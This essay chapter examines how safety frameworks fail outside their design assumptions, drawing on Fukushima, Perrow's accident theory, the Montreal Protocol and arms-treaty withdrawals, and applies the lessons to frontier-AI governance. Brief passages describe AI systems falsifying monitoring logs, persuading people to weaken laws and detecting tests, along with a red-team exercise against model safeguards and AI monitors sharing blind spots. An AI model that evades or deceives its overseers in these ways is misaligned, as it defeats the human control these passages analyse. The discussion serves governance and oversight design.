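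A regulator can also let developers expand a model's use as evidence of its safety accumulates. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 900,000 failure-free hours has a 90% chance of running for another 100,000 without failing, so a licence might let a developer add about a ninth of the model's accumulated hours at each step. A 10% chance of failure is tolerable when a failure would waste money, but much too high when it could kill thousands of people, and there the regulator has to rely more on containment. The count would start again whenever the developer substantially changed the model, which would give AI companies a reason to keep a well-understood design in service for longer, as aircraft makers do.

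## Testing a framework against conditions its designers did not assume

A safety case or a treaty limit can be sound for the conditions it was designed for and useless outside them. Engineers call those conditions the design basis. For a piece of equipment, it covers what the equipment must do and the range of values it must cope with, according to the US Department of Energy's definition, *Design Basis*. A seawall's design basis might be to keep out waves up to 5.5 metres high. Rules have a design basis too. For example, a speed limit outside a school usually assumes that the road isn't icy.

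Good performance under the conditions a system was designed for is weak evidence about how it will perform outside them. Suppose a power station stands behind a 5.5-metre seawall. Optimists think a 15-metre wave can't happen on that coast, and pessimists expect one about every 1,000 years. The station then runs for 40 years without a large wave. The chance of that is e^(−40/1,000), or 96%, if the pessimists are right, and 100% if the optimists are. Someone who started out thinking each side equally likely to be right should now give the pessimists a 49% chance.

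Forty years without incident therefore provide almost no evidence about how likely the wave is, and it would take about 3,000 such years to reject the pessimists' estimate with 95% confidence. Better evidence has to come from other sources, such as sand that ancient tsunamis left inland, earthquakes on similar coasts, or a test of how the station responds to flooding.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

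The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station is on Japan's north-eastern coast. Before 2011, its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several estimates of the largest tsunami the plant might face. The figures below come from the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident.

| Date | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 1960s | Wave from Chile's 1960 earthquake, as seen at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
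| By 2011 | Highest tsunami the seawalls could keep out | 5.5 m |
| 2009 | Standard Japanese method, with new data on the seabed and tides | 6.1 m |
| 2007–2009 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | About 15 m |
| March 11, 2011 | The largest wave that came | 14–15 m |

The Fukushima plant's original designers planned for a tsunami like the one that had crossed the Pacific after an earthquake in Chile, but not for an equally strong earthquake close to Japan. They relied on local records, which showed no large earthquake off Fukushima. Yet earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, both in similar geological settings.

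By 2009 TEPCO had two estimates of tsunami height at Fukushima, one of 6.1 metres and another of about 15. They differed mainly because the lower one used the standard method, which assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami. In 2002 a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had proposed a model without that assumption. Newer data on the seabed made the lower estimate more precise but did not test the assumption behind it.

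TEPCO raised some pump motors in response to the lower figure. For the higher one, it asked Japan's civil engineering society to review the models, and the review was unfinished when the tsunami came.

The earthquake cut the station's connection to the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as planned. The seawalls stopped the first wave. About ten minutes later the largest wave went over them and flooded the buildings. Of the 13 emergency generators, 12 stopped supplying power. Three of the 13 were cooled by air instead of seawater, a difference that should protect against a shared failure. But two of those three depended on electrical equipment in a basement that flooded.

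The flood also disabled the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4 within about 15 minutes. Operators there could no longer read the pressure or water level in the reactors, and had no procedure for losing generators and batteries at the same time. The station's designers had planned for an eight-hour blackout, but at Units 3 and 4 it lasted more than 14 days. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

The shaking also exceeded the design estimates, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes, but not against floods. A reactor building can survive slightly more shaking than planned, but slightly more water can flood a basement and disable the switchgear in it. Designers therefore need to know both how likely conditions are to exceed a system's limit and how abruptly the system fails when they do.

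### How shared causes defeat safeguards

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means several levels of protection, each designed to work if another fails. At Fukushima, one flood defeated three levels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will fail together once in a million times, since 0.01³ is 0.000001. Now suppose that a flood has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling all three. The chance of joint failure becomes

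0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001,

which is about a thousand times higher. Most of the obvious improvements then do almost nothing:

| Arrangement | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each safeguard ten times more reliable | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth safeguard in the same basement | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
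| A fourth safeguard above the water | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Testing the safeguards separately would hardly reveal the problem, because each would fail about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, and testers would need nearly 40,000 trials to tell those rates apart. Trials in a dry building wouldn't include the flood. If Fukushima's 13 generators had failed independently, each with a 1% chance, the chance of losing 12 would have been about 1.3 × 10⁻²³, and a result that small usually means the calculation left out a shared cause.

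Fukushima's 13th generator, which was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground, kept running through the flood. It supplied Unit 6, and staff later connected it to Unit 5. Both reactors had already been shut down for some time, which made them easier to cool, and both survived.

Institutional checks can also fail together from a shared cause. A company's engineers, its outside adviser and its regulator may all rely on the same test data, so one false figure can mislead all three. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX and the regulator's approval of it both relied on Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites deprived inspectors of several sources of evidence at once.

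### What the inquiries said about the regulator

Japan's parliament set up its own commission, NAIIC, whose chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The commission blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The IAEA described a less deliberate failure. Several bodies shared responsibility for nuclear safety, and it was not fully clear which of them could order a company to act without delay. Japan had no rule requiring operators to reassess natural hazards during a plant's life. The regulator knew that TEPCO's new estimates called for further study, but it didn't demand protection in the meantime. A widespread belief that Japanese plants were already safe underlay these failures and discouraged people from questioning the plants' safety.

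Japanese courts disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers should have acted on the 2002 model. A district court found that the model had "a considerable scientific reliability" and ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). A higher court reversed the order in June 2025, according to Newsday (2025). The judge said the model was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work and that the tsunami was "not foreseeable", according to Nuclear Engineering International. In a separate criminal case, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of former executives, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

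A designer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a doubtful warning can still justify a cheap precaution. Suppose watertight doors and a generator uphill would have cost 13 billion yen. A manager might have given the 2002 model only a 10% chance of being right, and taken it to imply one such wave every 1,000 years. The risk over the next 20 years would still have been about 0.2%. If the precautions would have prevented a loss of 13 trillion yen, that risk would have justified spending up to 26 billion yen on them.

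After the accident, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with stricter rules on natural hazards. But a company can also falsify a design basis. To restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking they might face. It told the regulator that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. Its employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

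The new regulator had called Hamaoka's estimate "generally appropriate" in 2023. It learned of the fraud from an outside tip in February 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. The company's president and chairman announced their resignations in September 2026.

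Stricter rules couldn't fix this because the regulator was still judging results the company had selected. The regulator could have made the company commit to its 20 calculations before running them, or asked to see every calculation, including the discarded ones. A regulator with the skills to run some calculations itself wouldn't have to rely on a tip.

### Whether good organisations can prevent unforeseen accidents

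TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave of about the right height three years or so before it came. The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more worried about accidents that nobody foresees. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems with two features:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't immediately see.
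- **Tight coupling:** one step quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for people to pause and improvise.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, but nobody had planned for the combination.

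Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system works, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, since they add parts and so more possible interactions. Perrow also thought organisations faced a contradiction, because complexity requires people on the spot to think for themselves, while tight coupling requires them to follow rehearsed orders at once. He concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons, were not worth their risks.

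Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In these high-reliability organisations, leaders put safety ahead of output, and people check one another's work and train continually. Authority also shifts with the situation. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. This is a good answer to Perrow's contradiction, because the same crew can follow orders in routine work and use its own judgement in an emergency.

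Nobody can practise real meltdowns the way an aircraft carrier's crew constantly practises landings. The Berkeley group also chose to study organisations with good safety records, and some of those organisations may have been lucky.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured the Berkeley group, since the military had money, discipline and constant training, and had never accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon. Sagan found many near misses in declassified records.

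On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm also sounded at nearby bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In another case, a safeguard created the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if communications failed, the crew could report whether the base still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the base and the bomber together, much as they would have in a Soviet attack.

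Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, and added that organisations often learned little because they had reasons to hide or excuse their mistakes. A defender of the Berkeley view can reply that some safeguards worked, because every near miss stopped short of disaster, but we can't tell from the record how much was due to safeguards and how much to luck. No accidental nuclear war occurred in the 44 years between the first Soviet nuclear test and Sagan's book, but that is only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that such wars happen less than about once in 15 years on average.

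The high-reliability research is therefore most useful for deciding how to run a dangerous system, and Perrow's for deciding which systems to run and how to design them. Designers can sometimes loosen the coupling, for example by adding a delay so that people can cancel an automatic action.

### Safety as control from operators to legislators

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases, looks for the causes of accidents well beyond the control room. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies the ideas in Leveson's book of the same title to AI. The essay's author modelled the risk of losing control of AI for Britain's AI Security Institute.

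In this view, safety is a control problem at every level. Operators control a machine, managers control operators, regulators control companies, and legislators and courts control regulators. Each level sets limits for the one below and needs reports back from it. Each also needs accurate information, a sound understanding of what it means, a way to decide, and the power to act. An accident can happen when one of these is missing, even if every machine works as its designers intended.

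At Fukushima, TEPCO had information about a 15-metre wave, but the reports that reached its regulator didn't lead to an order. A better pump would not have fixed that regulatory failure. Leveson also warns that standards can take years to write or change, so a regulator may be controlling a technology that companies have already replaced.

AI adds a problem that seawalls don't have, because an AI system might undermine the controls on it by falsifying the logs that its developer uses to monitor it, or by persuading people to weaken a law. AI that automates research also leaves fewer human researchers to notice a problem and report it. The essay therefore argues that loss of control would probably develop as a series of failures at different levels, each making the next more likely. This account organises the risks but offers little evidence of how likely they are. AI could also strengthen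 several of these levels, for instance by helping officials investigate incidents faster.

### A method for testing assumptions

Around 1990, researchers at RAND developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army, which had to plan for a world without the Soviet threat. A version for safety rules has four steps:

1. **List the assumptions** that would make the arrangement fail if they turned out to be false.
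2. **Choose a sign** that would show each one to be false, or likely to become false.
3. **Assign someone to watch** for it who doesn't lose money or status by reporting it.
4. **Fix a fallback** in advance, with a deadline for using it.

TEPCO could have listed the assumption that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a large tsunami. Someone outside the company would have watched for a sign that the assumption was wrong, which might have been any official assessment that such an earthquake was possible or any calculation that showed flooding inside the buildings. As a fallback, TEPCO could have had six months from that sign to put spare generators and batteries uphill. The station's administration buildings already stood on ground about 35 metres above the sea.

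A warning sign should trigger action when there is serious doubt, without waiting for proof, because the proof may be an accident. It also has to appear early enough for officials to respond. If they check for it every three months, take three months to decide and need a year to bring in the fallback, they need at least 18 months' warning. Early signs also produce more false alarms, so the first steps should be cheap and reversible.

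Finding the assumptions is the hardest step, since people rarely notice the ones they share. One way to find them is to hire critics to imagine that the arrangement has failed even though everyone followed the rules, and to write a history of that failure. Even then, if Perrow is right, the list of assumptions will be incomplete. An arrangement therefore also needs some fallbacks that don't depend on knowing the cause of a failure, such as the power to pause an activity, spare staff and emergency funds.

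### An assumption list for AI governance

Most proposals for controlling frontier AI depend on at least four assumptions. The signs and fallbacks below are examples that negotiators or legislators could adapt.

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Who watches | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger needs large data centres | The least compute behind any model with a dangerous capability falls to ten times the legal threshold | A government testing institute | Rules based on tested capabilities |
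| Capability changes more slowly than rules | Two new generations of models appear between reviews of a rule | An audit office that reports to the legislature | Permissions that expire unless a regulator renews them |
| Overseers can understand what they oversee | Evaluators miss flaws that someone planted in a model | Testers independent of the developer and the evaluators | No wider use until evaluators can find such flaws |
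| AI used in oversight is reliable | Several AI monitors miss the same planted violation | An outside auditor | Human checks and narrower permissions for the AI they monitor |

**Large data centres.** Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, so testers should warn of a dangerous capability while it still takes more compute than the threshold. If they warn when it takes ten times the threshold, and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the warning comes about two years ahead. If the compute needed falls by a factor of ten each year, it comes only one year ahead, which is too short for the 18-month response above. Testers will also miss undisclosed models, so the real margin may be smaller than it looks.

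The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the deadlines tied to its delayed technical standards now run to late 2027, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Permissions that expire would shift the burden of such delays from the public to developers. They would also let a slow or understaffed regulator block useful products, so legislators should limit such permissions to the few uses where a mistake could be catastrophic.

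Rost's April 2026 paper compares six arrangements, from software that advises judges on sentencing to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost asks the same six questions about each, such as whether outsiders can correct it and whether the people it affects can challenge its decisions.

Sentencing software uses a simple formula that its maker keeps secret. If a court ordered the maker to disclose the formula, any statistician could check it. Disclosure works less well for frontier models that can detect tests, because an evaluator with a model's weights and training logs may still not know how the model will behave in use. Disclosure also can't replace an independent assessor when a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result.

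Rost also identifies features that help, and the point at which each stops helping:

| Feature | Example | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on changes, agreed in advance | US rules for medical devices that use AI | The system can exploit the agreed limits |
| Public testing tools | Britain's AI Security Institute | The model recognises the tools and adapts |
| Several levels of authority | EU AI Act | No level can verify the system better than another |
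| Mandatory incident reports | US medical device rules, California's SB 53 | The company reports on itself |
| Physical inspection | Nuclear safeguards | AI capabilities have nothing physical to count |

Arrangements for more capable AI tended to do worse, but not consistently. Rost judged the American regulator of medical devices weak on only one question, but the oversight of simpler sentencing software weak on three. A strong institution can evidently make up for some of the difficulty. Rost gave every rating alone and concedes that six cases can't separate the effects of more capable AI from those of weaker institutions. The paper is better read as a list of places to look for failure than as a measurement of how fast oversight deteriorates.

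Its most useful suggestion is that the power to correct a system depends more on institutional design than on understanding. A regulator can have a model shut down without knowing how it works, but still needs a reason to order the shutdown. A law could partly solve this problem by making events that officials can observe, such as missing logs or a failure to find flaws planted as a test, grounds for a halt, so that nobody has to explain the model's reasoning first.

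AI monitors may share a weakness if they come from the same company or learned from the same data. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of violations. If their errors are independent, all three miss 1 violation in 8,000. But if a shared weakness causes all three to miss the same 2% of violations, at least 1 in 50 goes undetected.

An auditor can look for this shared weakness by planting violations and counting those that every monitor misses. Among 300 planted violations, independent monitors would have only about a 4% chance of jointly missing even one, whereas monitors with the shared weakness would jointly miss about six. The result covers only the kinds of violation that the auditor planted.

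AI companies reported in 2026 that their models had behaved in ways nobody intended. Those reports provide more assumptions for the list, including some about how well developers can contain a model before release.

### Layers, warnings and tolerable failures

Supporters of layered safeguards can accept all of this and still think the approach works. They claim only that several layers and an early warning can keep most failures small enough to survive and learn from, not that designers can foresee everything. The IAEA concluded after Fukushima that defence in depth "remains valid", provided that the layers are independent, varied and protected against outside hazards.

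The same tsunami provides evidence for this reply. All the operating reactors at the four other nuclear plants on that coast shut down safely. The IAEA also estimated that radiation doses to the public were low, partly because of evacuations and food restrictions. But many people were still living away from their homes four years later, so not everyone would call the failure tolerable.

Early warning helped much less at Fukushima. The tsunami came nearly nine years after the 2002 model and at least a year after the 15-metre calculation. A warning helps only if someone is required to act on it, so an arrangement that relies on warnings should name that person and set the deadline before the warning comes.

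Layered safeguards are safest where a failure is visible and limited, as when an AI system gives bad advice to a few customers. Before permitting an irreversible step, such as releasing a model's weights, a regulator should require at least one safeguard that would still work if the main assumption proved false, and should see it work in a test.

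## Keeping an agreement in force as technology and politics change

An agreement can stop working because the technology moves outside its terms or because a party leaves. If the agreement sets a compute threshold, a developer can train a dangerous model just below it without breaking any rule, and a government that gives proper notice can leave a treaty legally. Preparing for one problem can worsen the other. Quick amendments can help a treaty keep up with the technology, but governments may hesitate to join if others can later change their obligations.

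### How the Montreal Protocol kept up

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required richer countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine in the atmosphere from rising. Members then tightened the treaty repeatedly, and by 1992 they had agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

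They used a procedure called adjustment, which applies to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting where they vote on it. They must try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, according to the treaty text from Japan's industry ministry, METI. An amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, requires that majority to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. If 150 developing countries and 50 others vote, the developing countries could reach the two-thirds threshold of 134 votes alone, but they would still need 26 of the others.

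An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice, under a rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. No country has to ratify an adjustment, so members can tighten a limit in little more than a year. Adding a new family of chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs had replaced CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate.

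Three expert panels give members a shared set of facts to argue from, covering the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of alternatives. Hundreds of experts help prepare and review the atmospheric panel's report, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The technology panel was especially useful for setting deadlines because it could tell members which industries already had a workable substitute.

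A fund helps developing countries pay for the change. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The treaty also restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Once the main producers had joined, a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and its export market.

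Every country has ratified the treaty, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Over Antarctica, the level of these substances has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

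Chlorine levels are a better measure of success than the size of the ozone hole in a single year, because they depend much less on the weather. The 2025 hole was small, but a powerful polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, as CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) explains.

### Unexpected emissions of CFC-11

CFC-11 was once a standard gas for making insulating foam, but by 2010 members reported producing almost none. In May 2018 scientists at NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, announced that the amount in the air was falling too slowly.

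Their method resembled the accounts of a plutonium store. Sunlight destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total.

The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes and lost about 100,000 tonnes a year to sunlight. If the total fell by 45,000 tonnes in a year, about 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Scientists expected some emissions because old foam and refrigerators leak, but they expected those emissions to shrink. Instead, emissions rose after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

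Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded higher levels of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019 researchers used those records to trace 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

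Researchers detected this violation without needing access to a factory, but it took them about six years. That was soon enough, because ozone recovers over decades and a few years of extra emissions delay its recovery only slightly. They could locate the source of only about half of the increase in emissions, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

That gap remains. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on terms for the host countries. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured level in the air doesn't match what countries report, and encouraged one another to share emissions data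 voluntarily.

The treaty also exempts feedstocks, which are CFCs and similar chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% leaks, while production has risen. If leakage continues at that rate, it could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to 11), even if companies comply fully with the treaty. A designer who grants an exemption should therefore write down the number it depends on and have someone measure it.

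### Whether AI shares the conditions that helped

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) argues that the treaty's model could help with other global environmental problems. Several of the conditions behind its success are missing for frontier AI:

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within years, often from the same companies | None that does the same work without similar capabilities |
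| Producers | Few, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Few makers of advanced chips and few leading developers |
| Traces of a violation | Gas that spreads worldwide and lasts for decades | Possibly none after training ends |
| Time to respond | Decades | Possibly months |
| Gain from cheating | Cheaper foam | Possibly a decisive advantage |

Like CFCs, AI has few producers, which makes it easier to decide whom to regulate. The most serious difference is that AI lacks substitutes. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements, but an AI developer that accepts a limit gives up some of its most valuable work.

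The adjustment procedure transfers to AI better than the conditions do. Members of an AI treaty could use a similar vote to lower a compute threshold without ratifying a new treaty each time. But even a one-year procedure would be slow, since the compute needed for a given capability may fall three- to tenfold in that time. Negotiators could instead agree from the start on a schedule of yearly cuts to the threshold, and let members vote to stop any cut that proved unnecessary.

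The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules have changed much more slowly. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, a few months before the convention opened for signature. Members agreed to list Novichok agents only in November 2019, after an American, Canadian and Dutch proposal and a separate Russian one. This first change to the schedules took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury. The convention's general ban had already covered these agents. An AI treaty could likewise ban a dangerous use in broad terms and apply a threshold only to decide whom to inspect.

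### How states leave treaties

Many arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The member itself decides whether this has happened, though it usually has to state its reasons.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for withdrawal | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936 or later | 2 years, after which it ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
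| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then unlimited from 1995 | 3 months, with reasons | North Korea in 2003, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months, with reasons | United States in 2002 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 more | 3 months, with reasons | Nobody, but it expired in 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
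| Paris Agreement on climate change | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |

**North Korea.** In March 1993, during the dispute over its plutonium declaration, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and on January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. Many other members don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

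Even a full notice period would have given other countries little time. North Korea already held spent reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs, and the IAEA estimates that a state needs one to three months to turn such material into bomb parts. North Korea had also acquired part of its nuclear industry while it was a member of the NPT. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the treaty, but set no automatic penalty.

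The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to attack and then block the retaliation. By 2001 defensive technology had improved, the Soviet Union was gone, and President George W. Bush wanted protection against smaller states and terrorists. That December he gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

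Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. The two countries had signed a looser treaty on warheads a few weeks earlier, so arms control didn't collapse. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American exit, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

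### What ended with New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two governments extended it by five years in early 2021. The treaty allowed no second extension, so keeping legal limits after February 5, 2026, would have required a new agreement.

| | 2011 to early 2020 | Early 2020 to February 2023 | February 2023 to February 2026 | Since then |
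|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Binding | Binding | Russia suspended the treaty but promised to observe them | None |
| Inspections | Up to 18 a year | None | None | None |
| Full data exchange | Twice a year | Twice a year | None | None |

Inspections stopped because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. The two countries therefore lost most of their assurance about each other's forces well before the limits ended.

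Satellite images can still show how many missile silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. If a country has 400 missiles that can each hold up to three warheads, counting the missiles shows only that they carry between 400 and 1,200. New START required each side to declare the number on each missile, and up to ten times a year it let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. If a quarter of the missiles had carried more than declared, ten random checks would have had a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding at least one of them.

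Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration called for a new agreement that includes China. China has little reason to accept, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

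In February the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later there was no dialogue, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia's ambassador in Geneva said Washington had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). His statement is one side's account, and it is harder to check without inspections.

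The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They announced no arms control talks and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without concrete results.

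### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has no expiry date, but its members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, which American diplomats insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

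The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". He may prove right, but the failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and the treaty survived similar failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, which also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Because agreement requires consensus, any such dispute can block everything else. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote when consensus fails, but a vote on Iran's nuclear programme at the NPT conference would probably have deepened the division.

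### How a limit on frontier AI could end

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will eventually end, but few explain how. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap on training compute might end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some countries with weaker AI programmes stay out, and that no signatory can remotely shut down another's chips.

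Finke surveyed nine agreements: the START treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies the conditions under which members would consider its purpose achieved and end it. The survey is useful for comparing designs but contains some slips, such as giving the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three.

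Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, leave states enough freedom, can be verified by members, and have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Tracks danger | Freedom | Verifiable | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
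| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety does best on the most important criterion, but there is no agreed way to measure such progress. Finke describes a test in which paid participants spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its cap after the first result would have relaxed it too soon.

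Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions for relaxing the cap. The ozone convention of 1985 committed members mainly to research, and they agreed on cuts in Montreal two years later. In Finke's AI agreement, the cap would apply from the first day, while a new organisation spent up to five years working out the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

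A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the cap by the time the rival data centre was ready. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have notice periods of four months or less.

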